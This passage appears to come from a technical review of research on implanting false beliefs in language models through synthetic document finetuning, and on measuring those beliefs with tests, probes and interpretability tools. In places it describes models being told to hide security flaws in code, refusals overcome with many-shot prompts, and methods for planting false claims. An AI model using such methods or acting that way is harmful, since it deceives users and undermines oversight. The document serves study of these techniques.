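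In the published debate on the same claim, the SDF model defended the story in every turn, while the prompted model ended by calling its own account problematic. But the opponent's arguments were poor. It asked how a four-point margin could count as a decisive victory, although the model had not called it one, and suggested that such a narrow vote was unlikely to change the law so quickly. It never told the SDF model that the amendment had failed. A model with a true belief should also resist arguments like these. The debate shows how weakly the prompted model held the claim, but gives less evidence of how strongly the SDF model held it.

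Slocum and colleagues also pointed out well-known facts that contradicted the implanted claim. The SDF models still held to the claim, often replying that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", which let them accept the contradicting fact as well. This counts as robustness, but it also suggests that the models haven't worked out what the claim implies.

Evidence from an apparent outside source had much more effect. The researchers placed a model in a fictional setting where it could search the web, and had the search return the true description. The model's belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. When the search returned the false description to the original model, that model began to endorse the false claim, even though it had learned the true one in pretraining. For most classes, the two shifts were about equally large, so the drop is little evidence that SDF beliefs are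 shallower than ordinary knowledge. The drop would still matter to a developer who wanted an implanted claim to last, since a deployed model may search the web.

To test longer reasoning, the researchers used six of the claims and Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question in increasing depth, or to imagine that it had anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case, they told it to question whether its own knowledge was reliable. None of these methods consistently reduced its belief in the claims. In the example Slocum and colleagues published for the cake claim, the model reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens and acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, but still chose 450°F.

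Reasoning led the model to switch sides in at most about 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. The beliefs may be deep, or the model may never have learned to use its reasoning to question what it already accepts, an explanation that Slocum and colleagues raise. The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that, so it can't show what a model that reasons productively for longer would conclude.

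Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the claims implanted by SDF stayed level or rose with model size. All of these claims were false, so the larger models' greater knowledge apparently did not help them reject the claims.

### The model with two laws of gravity

The clearest conflict between tests concerns gravity. Newton's law says that the force between two masses is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

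and the implanted claim replaces r² with r³. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. A model's answer to an ordinary physics problem therefore reveals which law it used.

Wang and colleagues found that their finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but recognised that the law was false when it compared descriptions of that law and the correct one. Slocum and colleagues found a similar result in Llama. Their model used the false law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

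These results can be explained without assuming that the model secretly knew the truth and was only pretending when it solved the problems. The model may have had two competing tendencies, and the task may have determined which one it followed. Finetuning had made r³ the formula it most readily used when a physics problem called for one. A request to find the error in a text about gravity, however, gives the model a reason to look for conflicts with the great deal it learned about gravity in pretraining. Linear probes don't settle the matter, because standard and adversarial probes on these models give conflicting results for many of the implanted claims.

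As with the Eiffel Tower edits, the result depends on the test. A researcher using only physics problems would have reported that the implant succeeded, while one using only the critique test would have reported that it failed.

The claim about "ignore" comments produced a similar split. Wang and colleagues implanted it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used a system prompt to tell the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added "ignore" comments, which would have made the flaws easier to find. But its score on Generative Distinguish for this claim was close to zero, so it acted on the claim even though it rejected it on reflection. Stating the claim in the system prompt also led the model to add the comments, even without SDF. An action that fits a claim can therefore be useful to researchers without being good evidence that the model believes the claim.

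### How the grading model counts answers

In most of these tests, the grading model compares each answer with both descriptions, and the researchers drop the answers it finds ambiguous. If F answers fit the false claim, T fit the true one and A are ambiguous or refusals, then

belief rate = F / (F + T),

whereas the share of all questions on which the model showed the belief is F / (F + T + A).

The difference is largest for events after the knowledge cutoff. Models often refuse open-ended questions about these events because they are too recent. Slocum and colleagues put the refusal rate at about 20% for the finetuned model and 50% for the original. Suppose each model gets 100 questions and refuses at those rates. The split among the remaining answers is made up.

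| | Finetuned model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20 | 50 |
| Answers that fit the false claim | 72 | 30 |
| Answers that fit the true claim | 8 | 20 |
| Belief rate without refusals | 90% | 60% |
| Share of all questions | 72% | 30% |

Finetuning appears to add 30 percentage points if refusals are dropped and 42 if they are included. The gap is smaller without refusals because dropping them raises both models' scores, but raises the original model's more. Neither measure is entirely right. A refusal doesn't show that a model believes the true version, but a model that refuses half the questions does not firmly believe the false one either.

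The example also shows why a high score for this class may not mean that finetuning had much effect. The original models already favoured many of the false versions, because the researchers had chosen newsworthy events, which tended to be surprising. A model with no information about December 2024 would reasonably predict that the Assad regime would survive. A 90% belief rate after finetuning is a large increase if the original model scored 5%, but a much smaller one if it scored 60%.

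The rules for ambiguous answers also differ between tests. In the test of causal implications, the grading model is told to count an answer as belief in the truth if it fits the true description and never mentions the false details. In the Fermi test, an answer that mentions neither version's details counts as ambiguous and is excluded. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about bakeries, of which 30 assume the false 450°F, 10 assume the true 350°F and 60 mention no temperature. Its belief rate is 30/40, or 75%, under the Fermi rule and 30/100, or 30%, under the causal rule. The difference in rules alone would make the model seem to apply the false claim much more often in estimates than in answers about causes.

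Both rules have a justification. A surprising claim should show up in the answers of a model that believes it, so silence is some evidence against belief. But estimating a bakery's budget doesn't require mentioning an oven's temperature. The instructions for practical tasks are also stricter, telling the grading model to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt and not to count answers that merely go along with the task's wording. This is sensible because some tasks come close to stating the claim. In the Fibonacci task, for instance, the model is told that traders seem to place their orders around certain percentage levels.

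A fairer report would give all three counts for each test, next to those of the original model, so that readers could see the range of possible results. In the bakery example, the true share of answers that rest on the false claim could be from 30%, if none of the 60 silent answers do, to 90%, if all do.

### Recall without action

Models may act on an implanted claim less often than the tests of generality suggest. A team that regularly uses SDF to prepare models for alignment tests found in 2026 that its models could often recall an implanted claim when asked, but that the claim changed neither their reasoning nor their actions in the tests. The team worked mainly with two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and trained them on about as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues had used.

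The tasks may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues designed theirs so that the implanted claim would be relevant. For example, a model that writes software for an oven has to choose a temperature. In an alignment test, a model may be working on a long programming job in which nothing calls for a claim about the preferences of regulators, so it has to recall the claim and recognise that it applies. Similarly, in the charter experiment of Baines and colleagues, a model could still recite a set of rules after it had largely stopped following them.

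To remedy this, the team left out the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages, since both are meant to stop a model from bringing up its claim too often. It also made the documents more like the tests. For example, a document about cautious programming in TypeScript might affect a TypeScript job even if a general document saying that European regulators prefer cautious programming did not. Putting the tests' own prompts in front of the training documents worked best, but it damaged some models' ability to hold a normal conversation, so the team largely gave it up.

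These remedies make a claim more useful for a particular experiment, but they weaken the test as a measure of belief depth. If the training documents contain the test's own prompt, a model may have learned to connect that prompt with the claim, so passing the test is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. Leaving out the tag and the web pages makes the model recall the claim more often than it would recall an ordinary fact, whereas belief depth is a measure of how closely an implanted claim resembles an ordinary fact.

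When a model fails to act on an implanted claim, the failure should also be judged against how often models act on ordinary facts. A model that knows cakes bake at 350°F may still write oven code without setting a temperature. If the original model uses 350°F in 60% of such tasks and the finetuned model uses 450°F in 55%, the implanted claim affects the code almost as often as the fact it replaced. If the original model uses 350°F in 95% of them, the same 55% shows a much shallower belief.

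A single average score hides differences between behaviours. Suppose one model recalls a claim in 95% of direct questions and acts on it in 15% of tasks, while another manages 55% on both. Their averages are identical, but they suit different purposes. Wang and colleagues taught models false instructions for making dangerous substances, then used a prompt with 400 examples to overcome their refusals. The models nearly always gave the false instructions. That use depends on how a model answers a direct request, so the first model would be the better choice. An experiment that needs a model to behave as if nobody were watching depends on what the model does without being asked about the claim, and the first model would fail in 85% of tasks.

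## Can internalisation be read from a model's internal activity?

Internalisation can be read only in part from a model's internal activity. Researchers can often tell whether the model is treating a statement as true at that moment, but this doesn't show that it has internalised the statement. Probes trained on general knowledge classify most claims implanted through SDF as true, but they do the same for claims that are only in the prompt, even though models abandon those claims when challenged. A stricter kind of probe can separate most implanted claims from ordinary knowledge, but it may be detecting the style of the training documents rather than disbelief.

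### Why look inside?

Philosophers disagree about whether a system's beliefs depend only on how it would behave or also on its inner workings. On a dispositional account, believing a claim means being disposed to speak and act as if it were true. On an interpretationist account, a system believes a claim if attributing that belief makes the best sense of its behaviour. On both accounts, two models that would answer and act alike in every situation have the same beliefs, even if their inner workings differ. A representational account also requires an inner state that stands for the claim and helps to produce the behaviour, so a model could act on the claim flawlessly without believing it.

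The functional sense of "belief" in this literature is closer to the first two accounts. There is still a practical reason to look inside, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain by comparing models with people. Economists can elicit a person's credence, or degree of belief, by paying for forecasts. If the person announces a probability x, the payment in dollars is 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. For somebody whose real credence is p, the expected payment is

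1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²,

which is highest when x = p. A person who is 80% sure expects 84 cents for announcing 80%, but only 80 cents for announcing 100%, so honesty pays. A language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it.

Researchers can record every number in a model's computation, restart the model from the same state as often as they like, and change a single internal value to see what happens, none of which they can do with a person. Slocum and colleagues give another reason to study internal activity, which is that training might make a model act as if a claim were true without really believing it. They would expect such a model to represent the claim differently from facts it knows.

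### Four criteria for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and uses that mark to determine what it writes. They propose four criteria that such a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right about things the model should know | "Penguins can fly" reads as true |
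| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and don't depend on wording | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both read as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | The method works for cities but not for medicines |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Changing the representation makes no difference to the answers |

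A probe that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 shows why accuracy isn't enough to establish that a probe detects truth. It classified true and false statements well on their own datasets, which contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probe on some other negated sentences didn't fix the problem. The probe met the accuracy criterion on sentences without negation but failed the coherence criterion, so it was not detecting truth.

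More data can't fully solve this problem. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and for such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most people in the West believe. A method that searches only for logically consistent readings may also find "most Westerners believe this" instead of truth, because that property roughly follows the rules of logic too.

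Evidence on the other two criteria is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activity can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. This counts somewhat against uniformity. To test use, they asked a model whether a statement was true, altered its activity along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the model relies on the representation, which a probe's accuracy can't establish.

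These criteria don't fit implanted claims well. Accuracy means the readings match the facts, but an implanted claim is usually false, so a successful implant should make the reading wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest first establishing a method on true beliefs, then extending it to false ones. The simpler of two experiments by Slocum and colleagues roughly follows this plan.

### A probe trained on general knowledge

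To train a truth probe, researchers show a model many statements that they have labelled true or false and record its activity at the last token of each one. This activity is a long list of numbers, h. The probe assigns the statement a probability of being true,

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and the researchers adjust the weights w and the constant b until these probabilities fit the labels. The model itself doesn't change. Because w is a direction in the space of possible activity, people speak of a "truth direction".

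Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 statements unrelated to the implanted claims. Each statement placed a real entity in a category. For example, one prompt described Líneas Aéreas La Urraca as a Colombian airline, offered two categories, and ended with a correct or incorrect answer. They checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

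The next test used two-option questions about each implanted claim. For the cake claim, one version of the question ended with the answer 450°F and the other with 350°F. The implant counted as successful if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

All but the most egregious claims implanted through SDF scored highly on this measure, meaning that the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Claims given only in a system prompt also scored highly, although the same models readily gave them up under questioning. The probe apparently detects what a model is treating as true in the current context, whether that comes from the weights or the prompt.

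The probe may detect even less than that, because all its training examples ended with an answer to a two-option question. It could have learned to recognise whether the answer was the one the model would have chosen, in which case its reading would add little to asking the model directly. When Slocum and colleagues applied the probe to ordinary question-and-answer exchanges, the SDF and prompted models got only moderate scores, and the unmodified model scored high. They suspect that the probe doesn't carry over well to that format. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, this is a weakness in uniformity.

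The readings did distinguish the two methods when the researchers added the warning from the self-scrutiny test to the system prompt. They fell further for prompted claims than for SDF claims, matching the pattern in the models' answers.

### A probe that searches for any difference

The second experiment is a harder test, because a claim can resemble true statements in general and still have some feature that distinguishes it from them. To search for such a feature, Slocum and colleagues added the implanted claims to the probe's training data and labelled them as false. They call this adversarial probing.

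They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in it at once, each with 40,000 synthetic documents. They added 20 facts that they had not implanted, for a total of 60 topics. They trained a probe on the model's activity at layer 15 for 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this with each topic left out in turn. A probe can't pass this test by memorising which claims are false, because it has never trained on the claim it has to classify.

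The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including those implanted by prompting. They missed every SDF claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues describe the missed claims as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction separates the two.

The experiment shows only that one training procedure, using examples from 59 other topics, found no direction that also worked for these claims. The procedure would miss a direction specific to a single claim or a difference that isn't linear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues faced the same limitation when their probes failed to recover a source's tag.

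The result for events after the cutoff is also less surprising than it looks, because the original model already treated many of those claims as plausible, so the finetuned one had little basis for representing them as false. One of the five, as it appears in the published list, is true, since an attacker did shoot Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025. The three missed claims about earlier events are stronger evidence for SDF, because reports of the real events should have been in the training data.

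### Distinguishable does not mean disbelieved

Slocum and colleagues warn that even when the probes do detect a claim, the model may not know that the claim is false. Synthetic documents use different wording from ordinary text, and the model was trained on them last. Either difference could leave a trace in the model's activity that a probe can detect, even if the trace has no bearing on what the model accepts.

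The 20 implanted true claims control for this. They came from the same document generator and training run, so a probe that marked everything synthetic as false would misclassify them. The 20 facts that were not implanted also test whether the probe still classifies ordinary knowledge correctly.

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted true claims from the probe's training data, so the new probes could use any trace of synthetic text. These probes detected the five false claims about events before the cutoff more easily, although two still passed to a substantial degree. All the claims about later events passed as before. SDF therefore does leave traces of the training documents, and including implanted true claims in the probe's training data affects the results.

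To find out what the probe was responding to, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction and each f is how strongly that feature is active. People can often work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. The researchers trained a probe in a simpler way, using the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones, and compared its direction with each feature's direction. A positive score links a feature to truth, and a negative score links it to the implanted falsehoods.

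| Feature, judged by the texts that activate it | Score |
|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported ideas | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical physics, such as a snail circling the moon | −0.26 |
| Being normal or statistically typical | +0.34 |
| Answers to classification tasks, such as "true" | +0.33 |
| Traditional, cautious or responsible choices | +0.31 |

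We would expect the first two features if the model represented the claims as false. The third suggests that it may represent them somewhat like hypothetical scenarios. The features for normality and caution suggest a more mundane explanation. The synthetic documents often present the claim as a startling discovery, so they contain many more words for surprise than ordinary web text. A probe could pick up on those words without detecting any doubt.

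The implanted true claims may not fully control for this last effect. A document about a well-known truth is less likely to describe it as surprising, even if the same generator wrote it. A better control would use true but surprising claims, or false claims in documents that describe them as ordinary. The probe's direction seems to mix falsity with oddness, and the scores don't show which one it detects in a particular claim.

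### The Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled examples, and it can find information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no labelled examples and is less likely to pick up unused information. It translates activity in a middle layer into the words that this activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

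Suppose h_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ and one position in the text. A small change in h_ℓ alters the final layer's activity at that position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for very small changes. The researchers compute it at many positions in a thousand texts and take the average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendency. To read a particular activity vector, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the steps by which the model normally turns its final layer into word probabilities:

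lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities, which gives a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the final layer.

Sutradhar and Roger used this lens to check whether their prompt-conditioned model internally treated the claim in its tag as false. They fitted a lens to the original Qwen3-8B using 24 short texts. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words expressing falsity or confusion, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. At the end of the tag, just after the model had read the claim, the averages were as follows.

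| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | Another SDF model's claim | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The SDF models provide the most convincing comparison. Each one produced falsity words for other false claims but almost none for those it was finetuned on, so finetuning can't simply have disabled the readout. For the prompt-conditioned model, false claims in the tag looked just like true ones.

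Sutradhar and Roger also took readings during the answers, with similar results. The original model wouldn't normally assert a false claim, so they had it process answers written by the prompt-conditioned model. This makes the comparison less clean, because some of the original model's falsity words could be a reaction to text it wouldn't normally write. The readings at the end of the tag don't have this problem.

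Another check weakens the result for the prompt-conditioned model. The researchers put well-known false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model averaged 1.46 falsity words with the tag and 1.74 without it. After training, the averages were at most 0.01 with the tag and about 0.3 without it. Training was supposed to make the model accept claims only in the tag, but most of the signal disappeared outside it too. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same results, so an outdated lens didn't cause the drop. The model may have become less inclined to flag falsehoods in any system prompt, which would explain part of the drop.

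The lens was also a poor guide to which claims the model would defend. Across 80 claims, the rank correlation between the falsity reading and how often the prompt-conditioned model held out against push-back was only 0.03. Most readings were close to zero, which left little variation to correlate. After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so claims with more falsity words did tend to collapse more often. The lens reading would correctly identify the claim that this model never defended to the end in 79% of pairs containing one such claim and one that it sometimes did.

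The lens is only a partly independent check on the reinforcement learning. The training rewarded what the model wrote and not its internal activity, but the lens measures what a model is disposed to say, and the model was rewarded for asserting the claim. Gurnee and colleagues showed that training of this kind can change what the lens reads. They taught a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks, and the model's behaviour improved. Removing the directions for those words from its activity reversed part of the improvement. By the same mechanism, training a model never to call a claim false could remove "false" from the readout. The readout alone can't show that the model's belief has changed. If the change also altered the model's behaviour, as it did in that experiment,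 it would be reasonable to call it a change in belief.

Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, and some readouts make no sense to people. It also doesn't show how concepts fit together, so the word "false" may be prominent without any indication of what is false. Well-practised processing can bypass the representations that the lens reads, so the lens might show nothing when a model automatically discounts a claim. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that it is easy to read too much into such results after the fact. Counting words from a fixed list reduces that risk.

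### Where a finetuned fact comes from

Probes and lenses read a model's activity. Another approach is to ask which parts of the finetuned model produce the answer. In the experiments of *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the researchers mixed a model's weights from before and after finetuning, setting a switch γ for each component c at each token t:

weights used = θ_c(before) if γ_c(t) = 0, and θ_c(after) if γ_c(t) = 1.

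If using the new weights in only a few places restores the new fact, those places are sufficient to produce it. If the fact disappears when the new weights are everywhere except those places, they are also necessary. Copying activity from one run to another is worse at separating sufficiency from necessity, because it overwrites everything the model had computed up to that point.

The researchers taught four models 1,000 sets of facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They found that the models could reach an answer by two routes, which they call enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the model adds the new information while it reads the first actor's name and carries it forward. In recall, it retrieves the information only at the last token before the answer. Either route alone was sometimes enough. When the researchers used the new weights at every position except the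 first actor's name and the last token, accuracy was close to zero.

In Gemma and Llama models, recall depended mainly on the feedforward networks in the last layers and on the attention mechanism's output matrix. It also required attention weights trained on the type of question being asked, but these could come from a copy of the model that had not been trained on the fact. This fits the finding of Jang and colleagues that models learn to retrieve facts separately from learning the facts themselves.

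Where a probe reads the model's activity therefore matters. If a model uses only the recall route, a probe at the actor's name could find nothing even though the model answers correctly. This route might also help explain why models that can state a fact often can't use it as a step towards something else, since the model would retrieve the fact too late for further processing. The experiments covered only single-step questions, so this explanation is a conjecture.

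But the method doesn't distinguish belief from repetition. The results were much the same when the researchers shuffled the casts of real films, so that the new facts contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. A model can evidently retrieve a false cast by the same routes as an invented one. The tests also used small models and counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely. When the researchers used 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films instead of templated sentences, each route alone was weaker, but the two together still nearly matched full finetuning.

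### Stable readings and unstable answers

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) directly compared internal and behavioural measures in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They examined how easily a model gives up a true statement, such as that Surat is in India, when it has to accept unrelated statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

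In the behavioural test, models were given 100 such statements before being asked whether the true statement was correct. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the extra statements but not with them. For statements about cities, the median rate across 21 models was a little over 50% with invented names and 27% with fictional ones. For word definitions, it reached 67% with one set of invented names.

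In the internal test, the researchers retrained a linear probe with the extra statements labelled as true, then measured the share of true statements it no longer classified as true. This share was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions.

In the internal test, the models never had the extra statements in their prompt, so their activity for "Surat is in India" was the same in both conditions, and only the probe's labels changed. The low rates mean that relabelling other statements hardly moves the probe's boundary between true and false. The experiment doesn't show whether the models still knew the truth while their answers wavered. To test that, researchers would have to read the models' activity while the extra statements are in the prompt.

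If a model gave up an implanted claim on the same test about as easily as a familiar fact of similar difficulty, that would be evidence that it had internalised the claim deeply. Dies and colleagues found that retractions were concentrated among ambiguous, technical or obscure statements, so the implanted claim would need to be compared with ordinary facts that are equally obscure.

### When internal and behavioural evidence conflict

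Behavioural scores depend on how a grading model treats vague answers and refusals. If a claim also passes a probe, whose score doesn't depend on that grading, the result is unlikely to come only from the grading rules. For SDF, the behavioural and probe results broadly agree. Egregious claims tend to fail under critique and on both probes, while the most plausible claims pass every test.

A model's internal activity sometimes suggests that it has internalised a claim when its behaviour suggests otherwise. Claims given in a system prompt pass the standard probe, but the model abandons them in a debate. The prompt-conditioned model shows almost no falsity words for a tagged claim, yet gives it up in more than half of the push-back conversations. Behaviour should usually take precedence in these cases, because an internal reading describes only one moment. A model may treat a claim as true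 when it first reads it but drop it after two objections. Repeating the reading after each objection would show whether the internal state changes along with the answer or the model merely gives in to the user.

The opposite conflict is harder to resolve. Models usually defend subtle falsehoods implanted through SDF, such as the one about Roman concrete, but adversarial probes can still detect most of them. On a dispositional account, the model believes these claims if the behaviour holds in every relevant situation, whatever the probe finds. On a representational account, the answer depends on what the detected difference does inside the model, which the probe doesn't show.

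Researchers could test whether the model uses this difference by shifting its activity along the probe's direction, towards or away from the side where ordinary facts lie, and checking whether it then relies on the claim more or less. If even large shifts had no effect, the difference would probably be a leftover from training that the model does not use. If the model stopped recommending 450°F, the direction would meet the criterion of use, and the case for some stored doubt would be much stronger.

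A difference that the model ignores today could still matter later. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF might use that difference to infer that the implanted claims are false.

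## Do models also learn that a claim is fictional, false or unreliable?

Models learn what a document says much more readily than they learn whether it is true. Models finetuned on documents with clear warnings that the content was false usually came to believe it anyway, unless it contradicted basic facts. Two methods did make a model treat such claims as fictional, and both relied on example answers that called them fictional.

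### Content and standing

A reader learns both a text's content (what it says) and its standing (whether it is fact, fiction or error). Somebody who has read the Harry Potter novels can describe Hogwarts in detail and also knows that it is fictional.

Models learn during pretraining whether many things are real or fictional. Sutradhar and Roger found that Qwen3-8B gave well-known fictions such as Hogwarts an average probability of 0.002 of being real. After SDF on a single false claim, the average rose only to 0.06, a far smaller rise than for unfamiliar inventions such as the mineral orrenite.

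Models also use information about a claim's reliability when it is in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given conflicting claims clearly preferred the one from the more credible source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a wrong answer swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was only the user's belief.

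Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which wording applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but these models could clearly use them.

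Training data often lacks labels that mark claims as false or unreliable. Gracia checked a public dataset of EU law for 2,082 errors that had been officially corrected, and found that 95.5% were still uncorrected. A corpus of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of them it didn't mention the retraction. Gracia suggests adding a field that points to the correction, so that people who build datasets can remove, replace or flag the faulty text. Flagging would help only if models learn from the flags during training, which Gracia did not test.

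### Warnings in training documents

Slocum and colleagues did test flags of this kind, by adding warnings to their SDF documents and to conversations that taught the same claims.

| Addition to the training text | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the document is synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false | Lower for egregious claims only |
| The same sentence, with a summary of the story and of what is false in it | Lower for egregious claims only |
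| A statement that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A warning inside a training conversation | Lower for egregious claims only |
| An instruction at the top of a document to pretend that the story is true | No belief in egregious claims, and less belief in others on one of the harder tests |
| The same instruction in the system prompt of a training conversation | No belief in any class of claim |

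The models understood the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they pointed to the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, yet came to believe their claims when trained on them. After SDF, the models rated documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, such as the Kansas amendment, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

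Slocum and colleagues found that teaching a model about SDF did not reduce its belief in an implanted claim either. They tested this by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting a claim and, separately, by putting the post in the system prompt of a model that already had an implanted claim.

The apparent credibility of the source also had little effect. The models believed the claims equally whether the documents attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. Making poor documents more consistent, or stating the claim in them more directly, had a much larger effect.

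The instruction to pretend was the only addition that prevented belief in every class of claim. It appeared in the system prompt of training conversations, which the researchers removed before testing. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary, truthful behaviour. Contextual shadowing may also have contributed. The system prompt contained the whole false story, so the model could already predict much of each answer and had less to learn. Shadowing can't be the full explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the story and did not prevent belief. The models may hardly have learned the story at all, so the result doesn't show that they learned it as fiction.

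Rewriting a false statement is an alternative to labelling it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained models on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts stated the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on the corrected versions and 1 for those trained on neutral text. The experiment didn't train any models on the false posts with a warning attached, so it can't show how rewriting compares with labelling.

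### Editing the training gradient

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tried to teach a model whether a claim is fictional, false or unreliable without putting warnings in the documents. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Earlier work had shown that models trained on such documents believe the claims despite strongly worded warnings before and after the text, an effect known as negation neglect.

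In Penman's method, a small module called Goggles adds a correction r̂ to the ordinary training gradient g at each step k:

φₖ = Adam(φₖ₋₁, gₖ + r̂ₖ)

φ is the weights of a LoRA adapter, the only weights that change, and Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into weight updates. The module computes the correction from the adapter's inputs and outputs and the gradient that reaches it. The module is not used after training, so the result is an ordinary adapter.

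The module has to learn which corrections to make, and its own training repeats four steps:

1. The original model answers questions about a claim with the source text in its prompt, along with a note that the text is fictional. For example, it gives the strength of an invented polymer but adds that neither the polymer nor its discoverer exists.
2. A new adapter trains on documents about the claim, without the note, while the module edits its gradients.
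3. The adapted model processes the same questions with neither the documents nor the note. A KL divergence measures how far its predictions are from the answers in step 1, and another measures how far it has moved from the original model on unrelated questions.
4. The module's weights change so as to reduce the sum of the two divergences.

Penman generated the step 1 answers once and reused them. The training data covered about 4,000 invented subjects and four larger collections of documents. Training one module took about 12 hours on 16 H100 chips. Penman could then apply the module unchanged to documents on new subjects.

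For the main tests, Penman trained new adapters for Qwen3-8B and measured how often their answers treated the planted content as false. Two tests used the Sheeran claim and a story about a fictional dentist in Portland, each with about 10,000 documents mixed with as many ordinary texts. The other two used 24 invented novelists and a mixed set of 50 other invented subjects, with a separate training run of only 20 steps for each.

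| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Goggles, claim framed as fictional | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, claim framed as a planted test | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

With warnings, the models treated the content as false in about 9% of answers on average, compared with 15% without them. The warnings therefore gave no overall benefit. They probably did no harm either, because most of the difference comes from the dentist story, where the score without warnings varied widely between runs. Penman's abstract gives roughly 91% for Goggles, although the four scores for the fictional framing average 88%.

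Context distillation, which trained the model to match answers from a copy with the note in its prompt, did at least as well as Goggles wherever Penman tested it. Goggles' main advantage is that it can be reused. Context distillation needs new questions and answers for every subject, which would have meant writing about 1,000 more questions for the two sets of short runs. Neither method clearly changed the model's scores on two general benchmarks.

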